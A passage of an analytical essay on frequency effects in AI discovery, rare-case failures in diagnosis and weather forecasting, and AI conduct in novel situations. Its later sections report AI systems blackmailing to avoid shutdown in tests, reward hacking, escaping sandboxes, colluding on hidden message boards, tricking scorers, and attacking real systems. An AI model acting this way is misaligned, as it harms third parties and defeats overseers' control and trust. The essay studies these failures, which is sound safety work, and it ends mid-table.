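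Zahavy makes another concession that weakens the claim about errors. He writes that Einstein was responding to a contradiction between Newton's gravity, which acts at a distance, and the field theories of electromagnetism. He thinks an AI searching the literature could plausibly find such a contradiction, which would give it an error to work on even though no measurement had gone wrong. Choosing a theory would be harder, because many could remove the same contradiction and the system would need some way to choose among them before the experiments existed.

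The claim about physical experience has also met objections. *LLMs Don't Pay for the Jump* (2026) points out that the claim does not fit Max Planck, who introduced the idea that energy comes in discrete packets, and cites a reply to Zahavy arguing that Einstein's route to general relativity was not the only possible one. The paper concludes that physical imagination may be enough for such a jump but does not seem necessary. Planck's case counts against the need for a body, but not against the argument about missing errors, because he had measurements to explain.

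The main argument does not depend on frequency, because a model could remember every rare fact perfectly and still have no reason to question Newton. But frequency may explain the appeal of Vulcan. Astronomers had discovered Neptune in 1846 from irregularities in the orbit of Uranus, so a hidden planet was the familiar explanation for unexplained irregularities in an orbit. *When the Canonical Completion Is Wrong* (2026) tries to make Zahavy's jump measurable in roughly this form, as cases where the default answer is demonstrably wrong. The question about walking to a car wash is a simple example.

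It is also unclear whether the principle was a new concept. Gravity and acceleration were familiar ideas, and the mathematics of curvature that Einstein needed already existed, so his friend Marcel Grossmann could supply it. Treating gravity and acceleration as the same thing was arguably a new combination of very common parts. If so, the hard part was seeing that this combination, out of a vast number, was worth years of work.

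### Collins on language and community

Harry Collins, a sociologist of science, argues in *LLMs can't do frontier science because they can't invent new language* that human intelligence lies more in groups than in individual brains. People learn what a group knows by immersing themselves in its language and activity, and scientists invent new language together when they face unforeseen problems. On his view, an AI that does not take part in such a community cannot make a genuine scientific discovery.

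Collins illustrates this with BACON, a program from the 1980s that its supporters credited with rediscovering Kepler's laws of planetary motion. BACON found a pattern in numbers that already fitted the laws, whereas Kepler first had to separate data from noise. Collins holds that computers can make discoveries in closed domains, where people have already agreed on what the entities are and what counts as a result. He includes mathematics, protein folding and molecular biology, which he calls "hypernormal" science.

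Frequency doesn't explain this case either. A word that a community will coin next year doesn't appear in today's text, so even a model that remembered every rare word perfectly would not contain it.

Collins gives good reasons to think that an isolated model could not do frontier science, but weaker reasons to think that a model working in a research group could contribute nothing new. Agents can read new papers as they appear and discuss them with researchers, although they cannot do the bench work that Collins thinks immersion requires, and their parameters don't change during the discussion. No individual scientist can establish new language alone either. His concession about closed domains also covers a great deal of science, including the molecular biology on which drug discovery heavily depends.

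### Paradigms and the vocabulary of the data

The Asimov Press essay likewise warns of "hypernormal" science, but bases its argument on how AI is trained. Most machine-learning systems learn to reduce prediction errors on data whose categories were chosen in advance. This makes them good at predicting that kind of data but, according to the essay, limits them to the concepts already in the data. An AI trained on Farr's records could have found subtler links between elevation and cholera, but would never have identified water as the cause.

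The essay also describes the Automated Mathematician, a program from the late 1970s that combined simple ideas and kept the interesting ones. It appeared to rediscover prime numbers, but many of its concepts were already implicit in how its creator had encoded mathematics in the program.

The argument applies well to a system trained on one kind of measurement, but less well to a language model, whose training data includes rival ways of describing the world. John Snow argued in 1849 that contaminated water spread cholera. A model trained on all the medical writing of the 1850s would have seen his theory, but far more writing about bad air. Because the right idea was rare rather than absent, frequency matters a great deal. A model with a strong frequency effect would have favoured the common theory unless the evidence was clear, just as GPT-4 turned unusual sentences into ordinary ones when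 it decoded ciphers.

The essay's example of relativity is a harder case. At first, Einstein's special relativity and Hendrik Lorentz's theory, which kept the ether, explained the known data about equally well. Einstein's advantage emerged over years, as his theory led to further results such as E = mc². No experiment available in 1905 could have been used to reward a system for preferring Einstein's theory. Physicists faced the same limitation as any method that relies on a checker.

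On the other hand, according to the essay, Darwin borrowed ideas from Charles Lyell's geology and Thomas Malthus's economics. If so, a major paradigm shift drew heavily on other fields, and models are trained on text from those fields.

### Laboratory results

A few hypotheses from language models have now passed experimental tests. *The Socratic PAUSE* (2026) cites Google's Co-Scientist, a system that proposes research hypotheses, as a reason Zahavy's claim remains in dispute. *Nature* published a paper about Co-Scientist in 2026, and laboratories have confirmed selected predictions from its hypotheses. This is good evidence that a model can propose something true that nobody had tested, but, as with OpenAI's list of theorems, selected successes don't show how often the system fails. People also chose which predictions to test, so their judgement may deserve some of the credit.

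Anthropic's work on protein design comes closer to a success rate. Claude designed binders, proteins that attach to a chosen target, for 15 targets. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude designed working protein binders* reports that the designs worked for 14 of them and that two outside laboratories tested them, although Anthropic published the results. Some of the work repeated earlier design contests. pharmaphorum's *Claude Science outperforms experts in protein binder task* adds that Claude had access to the entries for four of the six contests but was told not to start from existing binders. The result is impressive, but Collins would call the domain closed because the target and the measure of success were both fixed beforehand. Anthropic describes a binder as only the first step towards a drug.

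### The disputed enzyme system

Anthropic's announcement of 23 September 2026 claimed a more open-ended kind of discovery. In *Autonomous AI agents discover reverse transcriptases with tandem repeat arrays*, Yoon, Athukoralage and colleagues had Claude search microbial and viral DNA databases for unusual reverse transcriptases, enzymes that copy RNA into DNA. Such searches usually look for features scientists have specified in advance, so they miss other anomalies. According to Scripps News' *Anthropic’s ‘Claude-led’ CRISPR-like discovery is sparking controversy*, Claude was told to find "interesting new examples".

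About 950 agents worked for 21 hours and picked out 20 candidates. One agent noticed a series of DNA repeats, each about 200 letters long, beside the gene for a reverse transcriptase in large viruses that infect bacteria. The arrangement resembles CRISPR, a bacterial defence system that scientists turned into a tool for editing genes. The new system was named ART by Anthropic, whose scientists then found that the repeats are highly active when such a virus infects *Staphylococcus* bacteria.

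Biologists objected to how much Anthropic made of this. MIT Technology Review's *AIを「発見の主体」に据えるAI企業、科学の営みとのずれ* quotes one biologist's widely shared post saying that finding odd genes next to repeats is often the easy part. Aaron Engelhart of the University of Minnesota told reporters that the results were interesting but did not demonstrate gene editing or explain the mechanism. Feng Zhang, a pioneer of CRISPR gene editing, called the repeats "genuinely intriguing" in remarks that Anthropic released. According to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic unveils discovery of new enzyme system spotted by Claude model*, Anthropic's chief executive said that a Stanford team had independently described a similar but distinct system.

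Then Mario Rodríguez Mestre of the University of Copenhagen said that his group had studied the same enzymes for four years and had found the repeats and the partner protein more than a year earlier. The group had not published this. But *Did Anthropic’s artificial intelligence really make a scientific discovery on its own?* (The Irish Times, 2026) reports that group members had used Claude for three years to write code and draft manuscripts, and that Mestre said they had shared key findings with it. He worries that Anthropic trained later models on that material. Anthropic answered that it did not train Claude on any user transcripts, that its biology team has no access to them, and that it knew of no earlier publication describing the system.

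Outsiders cannot check this, and NDTV's *Did AI Discover A New Gene-Editing Tool?* says there is no established evidence that Anthropic used Mestre's work. The frequency effect makes one version of the suspicion less likely, because a few conversations among trillions of tokens would be very rare, and models recall rare items poorly. Yoon and colleagues also report that the session records show Claude examining the DNA directly and picking out the repeats.

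If Anthropic is right, Mestre's earlier work means that Claude was not first, but it also makes the result better evidence of Claude's ability. Claude would have found in 21 hours something that specialists had independently judged worth years of study. If Mestre's suspicion is right, we can learn very little from the result, because Claude may have been repeating or following a hint from its training data.

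Since then, nobody seems to have published a peer-reviewed version of the work or an experiment that shows what ART does. The pattern in the DNA exists, but whether it matters is still unknown.

By the definitions used here, ART was at most a new combination. Biologists already knew about reverse transcriptases, repeated DNA and partner genes, and they had learned from CRISPR that such arrangements can be important, which makes the agent's choice easier to explain. The case also shows how learning what is common can help with discovery, since a model that knows what DNA near these genes usually looks like is well placed to notice exceptions.

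### Whether ideas cluster around well-studied topics

A persistent frequency effect would make models propose ideas close to heavily studied topics and do worse on subjects with little literature. The ratings study doesn't settle whether either happens, because Bao and colleagues measured how similar the ideas were to one another, not how close they were to heavily studied topics. Non-reasoning models could all propose the same obscure idea, though they more likely converge on common ones.

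The reasoning models' wider range of ideas matches the cipher tests, where reasoning training greatly reduced dependence on task frequency. But the study did not measure whether the additional ideas were true.

AI ideas received the lowest ratings in social science. Bao and colleagues attribute this to competing interpretations in those fields, which leave a model no consensus to imitate. A shortage of training data might also contribute, but the researchers did not count how much text the models had seen on each subject.

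Sticking to popular topics doesn't seem to make AI-generated ideas more interesting to experts. In *Generating Interesting Scientific Ideas using Knowledge Graphs and LLMs* (2024), 110 researchers rated how interesting they found AI-suggested ideas. Ideas built from pairs of concepts that a model expected to be highly cited received a high rating 23.3% of the time, compared with 25.2% for random pairs, a small and statistically weak difference.

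Bao and colleagues already have most of the data needed for a direct test. Their raters came from 117 subtopics, so someone could count the papers on each subtopic in a public training collection and check whether ratings are lower for subtopics with fewer papers, separately for reasoning and non-reasoning models. Subtopics also differ in difficulty, but ratings of the scientists' own hypotheses by other experts in the same subtopic could help control for that.

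The clearest sign so far of a frequency effect on scientific ideas is that every model tested proposed too few null hypotheses. This shortage is a weak basis for predicting that AI cannot make discoveries, since a scientist who wants null hypotheses can ask for them.

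## Errors in rare situations with high stakes

A scientist can discard a bad hypothesis before it does any harm, but a wrong diagnosis or a missed storm warning can do harm at once. Some of the most harmful mistakes involve very rare diseases and storms. A system with a persistent frequency effect could have high average accuracy and still fail in those cases.

### How a good average hides rare failures

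Suppose a system handles 10 million cases, of which 0.1% are rare. It gets 99.5% of the common cases right and 70% of the rare ones. An error on a rare case does a hundred times as much harm as an error on a common one.

| Kind of case | Cases | Errors | Harm (one common error = 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Common | 9,990,000 | 49,950 | 49,950 |
| Rare | 10,000 | 3,000 | 300,000 |
| All | 10,000,000 | 52,950 | 349,950 |

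Average accuracy is about 99.5%. Rare cases make up 3,000 of some 53,000 errors, or less than 6%, but they cause about 86% of the harm if each rare error is 100 times as harmful as a common one. That ratio is only an illustration. Rare cases would cause half the harm if their errors were about 17 times as harmful as common ones.

A new version of the system could have higher average accuracy and still do more harm. If accuracy rose to 99.7% on common cases but fell to 50% on rare ones, average accuracy would rise to 99.65% and the number of errors would drop by a third, but total harm would increase by half.

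### Why tests miss them

A random sample of 1,000 cases contains about one rare case on average, and more than a third of such samples contain none. The sample would also contain about five errors on common cases, so the developers would see and fix those.

A perfect test result is weak evidence against rare failures. If a system fails at rate p, the chance that n independent trials all succeed is (1 − p)ⁿ, which falls to 5% when p is about 3/n. Passing 1,000 cases without a failure therefore rules out only failure rates above about 0.3%, with 95% confidence. If rare cases make up 0.1% of the total, a system that gets only those cases wrong could easily pass.

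The 3/n rule also holds only for situations like those in the sample. If a new kind of situation arises after release, the earlier trials give no upper bound on the failure rate there, however many trials there were.

Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, applied this reasoning to safety tests, in which testers send a model harmful requests and count how often it complies. A model that complies 1% of the time has less than a 5% chance of passing all of 299 such tests. But a clean result on 520 requests, the size of one public test set, barely distinguishes a compliance rate of 1 in 1,000 from half that rate, because it multiplies the odds of the higher rate by only 0.77.

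Kaur, who works at a security company's research lab, argues that testers should improve their methods before enlarging their test sets. Suppose an attack succeeds 90% of the time on an unsafe model and 10% of the time on a safe one. One failed attack is as informative as about 4,400 ordinary requests handled safely by a model with a harm rate near 1 in 1,000. Testers can design such an attack only if they know what kind of failure to look for.

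The problem gets worse after release, when a model may receive thousands of times as many queries as its testers sent. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (2025) proposes measuring how probable a bad output is on each test query, even if that output never appears in testing, and using these probabilities to estimate the risk over the larger number of queries. This method gets more information from a small test, but it assumes that the test queries resemble the later ones.

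Testing rare cases separately takes far fewer trials. A system that fails on 30% of them has a 97% chance of failing at least once in ten such trials. However, someone has to know which rare cases to collect.

### Language models on rare diseases

Medicine has such collections. Jiang, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *One Score, Two Decisions*, sampled 2,000 real patient records, each with a list of findings, such as seizures or short stature, and a confirmed diagnosis. They asked models for the most likely diseases and compared accuracy on diseases that affect at least 1 in 100,000 people with accuracy on rarer ones. These are some of the results, with two tools that match a patient's findings to curated disease profiles:

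| System | First diagnosis right, less rare diseases (%) | First diagnosis right, rarest diseases (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 39.2 | 4.6 |
| Baichuan-M2-32B, specialised in medicine | 46.9 | 7.6 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro without reasoning | 48.2 | 18.6 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro with reasoning | 49.5 | 22.4 |
| Exomiser, a matching tool that clinicians use | 21.2 | 13.3 |
| The researchers' own matching tool | 31.4 | 25.6 |

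The gap is 35 points for Llama and 27 for DeepSeek with reasoning. Reasoning contributed less than the table suggests, adding only 1.9 points on the rarest diseases among patients for whom DeepSeek returned an answer both with and without it.

Disease prevalence differs from frequency in training text. When Jiang and colleagues compared diseases that text mentions about equally often, the gap remained, so part of it may come from something other than training frequency, though they had too few matched pairs to draw a firm conclusion. Part of the gap also comes from counting every patient. Counting each disease once instead shrinks the drop for small models from 9–25-fold to 2–6-fold.

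The researchers' matching tool lost much less accuracy on the rarest diseases, which suggests that it is possible to diagnose those cases from the findings. But the patient records and the disease profiles partly come from the same publications. A stricter control for that overlap cut the tool's accuracy on the rarest diseases to 5.2%.

In *Diagnostic Accuracy of Large Language Models for Rare Diseases*, Nguyen, Yang and colleagues (2026) pooled results from 15 studies and also found lower accuracy on a benchmark with more very rare diseases. The systems' first diagnosis was correct in 52.0% of cases on a benchmark where 29% of the diseases affect fewer than one person in a million, and in 21.7% on one where 53% do. Nguyen, Yang and colleagues rated every result as at high risk of bias, most often because the test cases might have been in the models' training data.

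*Stepwise Diagnostic Evaluation of Chinese Large Language Models* compared four models on one common lung disease and one rare disease that affects several organ systems. The models did much worse on the rare disease, and their performance varied more, even with complete clinical information. Because the study included only one disease of each kind, it can't separate the effect of rarity from that of difficulty.

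### Storms missing from the training data

Nobody can remove all text about a disease from a commercial language model's training data and see what happens. Researchers have run the equivalent experiment on an AI weather model, a neural network that learns from decades of past weather to predict the next few days. The comparison with language models is only an analogy, because the weather model is a different kind of network trained on different data.

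Sun, Hassanzadeh and colleagues (2025), in *Can AI weather models predict out-of-distribution gray swan tropical cyclones?*, trained three versions of the FourCastNet model on weather from 1979 to 2015. One version had all the data. Another had no samples with tropical cyclones of Categories 3 to 5, the strongest classes. The third had an equal amount of other data removed at random. They then tested all three on 20 Category 5 storms from 2018 to 2023.

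The first and third versions forecast these storms fairly well but somewhat underestimated them. The version trained without strong tropical cyclones predicted moderate storms instead. When its forecast began with a storm already stronger than any in its training data, it predicted that the storm would weaken. Its output gave no sign of the error, and this version matched the others on the usual scores for global weather.

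The training data included storms outside the tropics with equally low central pressure, but these work differently and did not help. However, a version that had seen no strong cyclones in the western Pacific still had some skill there after learning from strong cyclones elsewhere. The model could therefore apply what it had learned to a new place, but not to a new intensity. Similarly, the small arithmetic models handled omitted digits worst at the ends of the range.

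FourCastNet is an early model, and newer ones do better on events that are rare in the training data but not absent from it. Zhang, Fischer and colleagues (April 2026) reported in *Physics-based models outperform AI weather forecasts of record-breaking extremes* that several AI models underestimated record heat, cold and wind, and that the errors were larger when records were broken by wider margins. A forecasting system based on the equations of physics did better.

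Wessel, Spuler and colleagues replied in October, in *Probabilistic AI models outperform numerical weather prediction models* (2026), that the comparison was unfair. The AI models in the April study had learned to predict the average of the possible outcomes, which smooths out extremes. Newer AI models produce dozens of possible forecasts, as weather services do with physics-based systems. Of the heat records set in 2022, 39% to 45% were hotter than every forecast from the physics-based system, compared with 9% to 21% for two AI models.

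The reply is strong but limited in scope. A routine statistical correction reduced the physics-based system's misses to between 9% and 16%, although the AI models still gave better probabilities for extreme heat. The AI advantage also became inconsistent when the researchers checked the forecasts against a different reconstruction of the weather. And a record for London in July may be an ordinary temperature in Spain, so many local records are arguably new combinations of familiar conditions. Wessel and colleagues say their results do not rule out that AI models have limits beyond their training data.

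Results for cyclones are similarly mixed. Chalumeau, Renard and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI Forecast the Extremes?*, found that one of the same AI models predicted cyclone positions better than a physics-based system for about 90% of the 2025 storms they could score. The AI model still underestimated peak winds.

### Looking things up and making rare cases

One remedy is retrieval, where a system looks up relevant documents when it gets a question instead of relying on what it learned in training. In the pooled studies, systems with retrieval, multi-step agents or extra medical training got 52.5% of first diagnoses right, compared with 35.4% for models on their own. Retrieval can work for patients developers didn't foresee, but only if someone has described the disease and the search finds the description.

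That second condition often fails. *CausalOdyssey* (2026) describes a system whose search left the right diagnosis out of its candidates for 340 patients, 30% of the patients in one benchmark. Reasoning about the candidates could not recover those cases, although a different tool had the right disease in its top 30 for 183 of them. Combining methods can also let a language model correct another tool's errors. In *Learning to Fuse LLMs with Ontology Rankers for Rare-Disease Diagnosis* (2026), a language model put the right disease first in 18% of the cases that a matching tool got wrong.

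Developers can also apply Ng's remedy and make the rare situation more common in the training data, using synthetic examples where real ones are scarce. Hakim and Agrawal (2026), in *Gray Swan Factory*, slightly altered the starting conditions of Hurricane Fiona, a 2022 storm, until a weather model sent it towards the US East Coast as a storm like Hurricane Sandy, but with an even lower central pressure. Sun and colleagues think physics-based simulations are a more promising source of such storms than generative AI, which had not been shown to produce realistic extremes beyond its training data.

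This remedy requires someone to foresee the kind of situation. It works best where a simulator can generate realistic examples from known laws, and no comparable simulator exists for an undescribed disease. Its benefits may also be limited to situations similar to the added examples. Nguyen and colleagues report that one model with extra training on rare diseases got 47.6% right on the diseases in that training but 7.0% on others, where a system using retrieval got 13.8%.

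### Abstaining when unsure

A system could instead pass uncertain cases to a person. In the example with 10 million cases, suppose it passed on 1% of common cases and 90% of the rare cases it would get wrong. People would review about 100,000 extra cases, and the system's own errors on rare cases would fall from 3,000 to 300. Nobody has to foresee the particular rare situations, but the system has to become less confident when it encounters them.

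Models often give no sign that they are unreliable in rare situations. Jiang and colleagues found that language models were badly overconfident on the rarest diseases, and FourCastNet gave no warning about the strongest storms. A standard statistical method designed to guarantee a chosen error rate also failed to achieve that rate on unforeseen diseases, which were missing from its calibration data.

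Abstaining also can't create right answers. If a model is right on 46 of 1,000 patients and answers only the 100 it is most sure of, at most 46 of those answers are right, however good its sense of its own limits. Jiang and colleagues write this as

accuracy on answered cases ≤ p / c

where p is accuracy on all cases and c is the share answered, with a maximum of 100%. None of the eight small general models they tested could reach 50% accuracy on the rarest diseases while answering a tenth of the cases. DeepSeek could, and did. Abstention therefore becomes more useful as accuracy on rare cases improves, even if the gap never closes.

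Withholding an answer can also harm patients. Jiang and colleagues cite evidence that clinicians miss more diagnoses when a model gives no answer than when they have no model, because they take the lack of an answer as a sign that nothing is wrong. Their own best method for choosing when to answer, based on the matching tool, never endorsed a diagnosis for the 217 patients with only one or two recorded findings. Such patients may be at their first appointment, when help would matter most. A model that can recognise its limits may also fail to act within them.

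### The record of people

People also do badly on rare events. According to Nguyen and colleagues, patients with rare diseases wait four to eight years on average for a diagnosis. *Performance of Large Language Models in Diagnosing Rare Hematologic Diseases* notes that most clinicians may meet only a few such patients in a career. This reply doesn't depend on foreseeing anything, because it changes the standard of comparison without reducing the errors. A system that misses many rare diseases may still be worth using if doctors miss more.

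But neither fact is an error rate, so neither shows who would do better on the same patients. It may also be fairer to compare language models with older diagnostic software. Reese, Chimirri and colleagues (2026) found in *Systematic benchmarking demonstrates large language models have not reached the diagnostic accuracy* that language models were still less accurate than traditional tools at diagnosing rare diseases.

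Models may also be more likely than people to make the same errors as one another. A patient whose doctor misses a disease can see another doctor with different experience. Zhang and colleagues found that AI weather models tended to make errors on the same events, possibly because they shared training data. If language models behave similarly, a second opinion from another model would catch fewer mistakes than one from another person, and the same mistake could occur at every hospital that uses similar models. A fair comparison would give doctors and models the same rare cases and count how often a second opinion corrects the first.

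## Safe behaviour in circumstances without precedent

A model that misses a rare disease lacks competence, the ability to reach a result. A system can also be competent in a new situation and still fail in its conduct, by pursuing something nobody wanted or using means nobody would accept. The last step of the sceptical argument, that safety in unprecedented situations requires doing well on new problems, is true but covers only competence. Good conduct might extend to new situations either more or less readily than competence does.

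### How developers train conduct

A model fresh from pretraining has learned from text by every sort of writer, so it can continue a conversation like a careful adviser or like a swindler. To make it behave like the adviser, developers fine-tune it, or train it further, on a smaller set of conversations in which an assistant behaves well. They also have people, or a model trained on people's preferences, score its answers, and use reinforcement learning to make the preferred ones more likely. Some developers add written principles, such as Anthropic's constitution for Claude.

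Demonstrations and scored answers teach a model through examples, and someone has to think of each kind of example. If a model learned good behaviour the same way it learns facts, it would behave well in situations that came up often in this training and unpredictably in others.

In Anthropic's 2025 tests, models from several companies sometimes blackmailed an engineer in a fictional scenario to avoid a shutdown. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) traced the problem in Claude 4 to its safety data, which consisted almost entirely of ordinary chats and included no tasks in which the model acted on its own with tools. They think that a model falls back on pretraining in situations its safety data cover poorly, and that pretraining includes many science-fiction stories about AI that behaves badly. Consistent with this, Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved more often in one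 test when the scenario gave the AI a name other than Claude.

If Kutasov and colleagues are right, a model that has learned too little about how to behave in some situation does what an AI in a typical story would do. GPT-4 did something similar when it could not decode a rare cipher and wrote an ordinary sentence instead.

### Whether competence and conduct fail together

Someone who believes in persistent frequency effects could find them reassuring. If rarity limits both competence and good conduct, a model that stops behaving well in an unprecedented situation would also lack the skill to do much damage. Models would still make ordinary mistakes about rare diseases and storms, but they would be unlikely to act both competently and against people's wishes in situations nobody had prepared for.

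Competence may instead extend further than safe behaviour. One reason is that checking and retrying help competence more. An agent can learn from a crash that its program failed, but it gets no similar signal when its aim is wrong. Developers are also rapidly adding tasks that train competence, and Kutasov and colleagues warn that standard safety data may not keep up.

Langosco and colleagues demonstrated such a gap in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021). They rewarded a game-playing agent for collecting a coin, which in training was always at the end of the level. When they put the coin elsewhere, the agent still got past the obstacles skilfully, but it ran to the end of the level instead of going for the coin. Getting the coin and getting to the end had earned the same reward in training, so the reward did not favour learning one goal over the other.

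The coin, the obstacles and the end of the level were familiar, and only their arrangement was new. The agent's skill carried over, but its goal did not. *Reinforcement Learning from LLM Feedback to Counteract Goal Misgeneralization* (2024) gives the conditions for this kind of failure: either the training situations were not diverse enough, or something correlated with the intended goal in training later stopped being correlated with it. Both conditions depend on which situations appeared in training, so frequency can affect conduct even where it doesn't affect skill.

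A second study, *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022), extended the idea from reinforcement learning to any learning system. It defines goal misgeneralization as a case where a model is able to achieve the intended goal in a new situation but its behaviour fits some other goal instead, which excludes models that behave incoherently.

*The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (2022) points out a risk for systems that plan with one model of how the world responds to their actions and another of which outcomes are good. Improving the first model makes a system less clumsy in new situations, but if the second is biased, it also makes the system better at achieving the wrong outcomes. Removing a frequency effect only from the system's competence could therefore make unprecedented situations more dangerous.

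Safe behaviour still depends partly on competence, because acting well often requires understanding the situation first. *Brain-Inspired Planning for Better Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) points out that an agent needs competence to judge a proposed target, since it has to work out whether and how it could get there.

### Narrow training that changes conduct broadly

The agents in those experiments were small and played simple games. Language models can apply behaviour learned from examples in situations very different from those examples.

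In 2025 Betley and colleagues fine-tuned a model on 6,000 examples of computer code with security flaws. The model began to praise dictators and recommend crimes in answers that had nothing to do with code. Researchers call this *emergent misalignment*, misalignment being behaviour that departs from what the developers intended. According to *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026), 20% of answers were misaligned on eight questions the researchers had selected, and 6% on 48 questions they had fixed in advance. Most of the effect disappeared when the researchers presented the same flawed code as material for a security course, so the code alone does not explain it.

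The model may treat the examples as evidence about who wrote them, and come to imitate a malicious author everywhere. Alternatively, the parameter changes that serve the narrow task may happen to affect other behaviour. The same 2026 study found a pattern of internal activity, present before fine-tuning, that seemed responsible for the effect. Suppressing it during fine-tuning prevented the broad misalignment, and adding it to an untouched model produced the misalignment. This fits the idea that fine-tuning brings out a character the model learned in pretraining. *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* (Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues, 2026) adds that the effect varies across questions, and that the model's internal activity before fine-tuning partly predicts where it will appear.

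The effect also occurs in larger open models and with other data. In *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026), fine-tuning Llama-3.3-70B on risky financial data raised the rate of misaligned answers from 0% to 40.7% and lowered the model's score on a separate honesty test from 56.3% to 46.2%.

These rates are hard to compare because researchers have mostly kept the original way of measuring. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) introduces a stricter test. It covers eight kinds of bad behaviour, compares each model with one fine-tuned on harmless data, and counts only misbehaviour outside the subject of the fine-tuning. Models with almost the same overall rate misbehaved in quite different ways, so the overall rate is a poor guide to what a model will do in a new situation.

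Emergent misalignment is strong evidence that models do not learn behaviour only case by case. Training on a few thousand examples about one subject changed a model's behaviour on subjects the examples never mentioned. Frequency may still matter indirectly, because the character the model took on seems to come from pretraining text, in which villains are common. Good behaviour that people have seldom written about might spread less easily to new subjects, but these experiments do not test that.

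Reinforcement learning can have a similar effect, since training with a lax checker can teach a model much broader misbehaviour than giving wrong answers. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes an experiment in which a large Claude model was deliberately trained on 80 tasks that allowed reward hacking, which means earning a reward without doing the task as intended. In simulations, the model broke out of its sandbox (an isolated computing environment), attacked outside systems and gave advice on making bioweapons to satisfy a grader. The same model before this training, and several public Claude models, did nothing as bad.

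### Teaching reasons instead of cases

If bad conduct can spread from narrow examples, good conduct might too. Kutasov and colleagues tried several ways of retraining Claude Sonnet 4 and measured how often it misbehaved in three fictional tests in which it could blackmail someone, sabotage research or frame someone for a crime.

| Additional training | Amount of data (million tokens) | Average rate of misbehaviour (%) |
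|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 22 |
| Refusals in scenarios like the tests | 30 | 15 |
| Refusals that also explain the model's values | about 30 | about 3 |
| The same, with more data | about 85 | about 1 |
| Advice to users who face an ethical dilemma | 3 | about 1 |

Thousands of examples of the right action removed only about a third of the misbehaviour. Adding the reasons for the action removed most of it. The last row is the most interesting because its examples look least like the tests. In them, a user faces the dilemma and the model gives advice, whereas in the tests the model faces the dilemma and has to act.

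The quality of the explanations seems to matter a great deal. Kutasov and colleagues had Claude rewrite each response in the advice data to fit the constitution more closely. Without that step, the rate was higher, at 19%, and barely below its starting level.

Claude Sonnet 4.5, which had trained on scenarios like the three tests, almost never blackmailed anyone, but it still misbehaved far more often than Opus 4.5 in situations unlike its training. A frequency effect on conduct would look like this. The result also shows how a developer can be misled, because training on scenarios like the tests removed the blackmail that would have warned of a problem but left much of the other misbehaviour.

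In another experiment, Kutasov and colleagues trained a model on documents about the constitution and on stories about AI behaving well, none of which targeted blackmail. The blackmail rate fell from 65% to 19%. In a separate study, researchers at Anthropic trained two groups of models on documents that gave different reasons for the same preferences about cheese, then trained both groups on identical demonstrations of those preferences. The two groups developed different preferences and political opinions in areas such as art and transport, each in line with the reason it had read.

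A principle seems to work for conduct much as a rule works for arithmetic, so the number of similar cases in training matters less. But the evidence comes from a company testing its own models, mostly small and medium-sized, in scenarios its researchers wrote. Kutasov and colleagues say they cannot rule out harmful behaviour in scenarios their tests miss. Anthropic similarly notes in a study of automated safety research that some failures may be so rare or recent that no benchmark measures them.

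### What agents did when tests went wrong

The incidents of 2026 are less tidy evidence, but the researchers did not write these scenarios. The Decoder reports that METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models, had already documented 44 cases in which agents at four large developers deliberately acted against their users' intentions.

In July, OpenAI was testing models on very hard cybersecurity tasks without the protections of its public products. Agents got round their isolation, exchanged messages on an unauthorised message board and broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. In *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), Wijk and Cotra of METR and Greenblatt of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, report that about 1,200 agents used the board and about 700 joined the attack.

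OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) names four contributing patterns: reward hacking, persistence at tasks that seemed impossible, unauthorised communication, and agents taking on one another's goals. The 898 tasks included 198 that no OpenAI model had solved before the incident, and those 198 made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board. Agents cheated mostly where honest work failed, and they were skilled enough to do so on a large scale.

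The agents had the relevant moral knowledge. Wijk and colleagues found that agents recognised the attack as out of scope and unethical, yet more than 90% of the 533 on the board during the attack took part. The agents thought the group's research into cheating would be useful, and they tended to help their peers. Greenblatt (2026) summarises that the most common reason for joining was to learn how the automatic scorer worked so they could trick it, and that agents only rarely seemed motivated to deceive people. Some agents refused to join. A frequency effect on knowledge of right and wrong would not produce this pattern, since the agents applied the rule correctly to a new situation and then ignored it.

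The situation was also partly familiar to the models. OpenAI found that an earlier training run had rewarded cheating by probing the computing environment, and that this cheating became more common during the run. Secret communication also increased, which OpenAI believes grew out of training agents to work together. The July attack surprised OpenAI, but it extended habits that training had strengthened. Wijk and colleagues did not examine how the behaviour arose in training, so this part of the explanation rests on OpenAI's account.

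Behaviour also depended on the instructions and software the model ran with. OpenAI later built a test of how readily a model attacks computing infrastructure during these tasks, and the tendency could drop more than a hundredfold under ChatGPT's usual setup.

Anthropic searched its own records after OpenAI's disclosure. Its *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reported that Claude models had gained access to the systems of three real organisations during hacking exercises. Anthropic had told the models they were in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration mistake had left them connected. At first, Anthropic judged the incidents closer to an operational failure than a model failure.

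Anthropic has since changed its mind, in an assessment that adds a fourth incident. It now blames the models' biased reasoning, which made them explain away evidence that the systems were real, and their recklessness in pursuing the task. Claude Opus 4.7 recognised that its target was a real company but assumed that the company was part of the exercise. Claude Mythos 5 kept concluding that it was in a simulation despite clear evidence to the contrary. An unreleased research model stopped once it realised that its target was real. This looked like the behaviour Anthropic wanted, but the model backed off in only about 5.5% of reruns from the same point.

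The configuration mistake does not explain every case. The UK AI Security Institute reported a separate one in which Mythos 5 took unauthorised actions after testers had deliberately given it internet access. Teaching principles was not enough either, since Anthropic had used the methods of Kutasov and colleagues on every model it released from Opus 4.5 onwards, including Opus 4.7 and presumably Mythos 5.

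Anthropic had never tested a hacking exercise with mixed signals about whether it was real and no solution within the permitted targets. It then built two simulated tests, one of a hacking exercise that nobody could solve within the rules, and one of coding tasks that nobody could finish without probing or breaking the sandbox boundary. These are the results:

| Model | Took a severely harmful action in the hacking exercise (%) | Tried to cross the sandbox boundary in coding tasks (%) |
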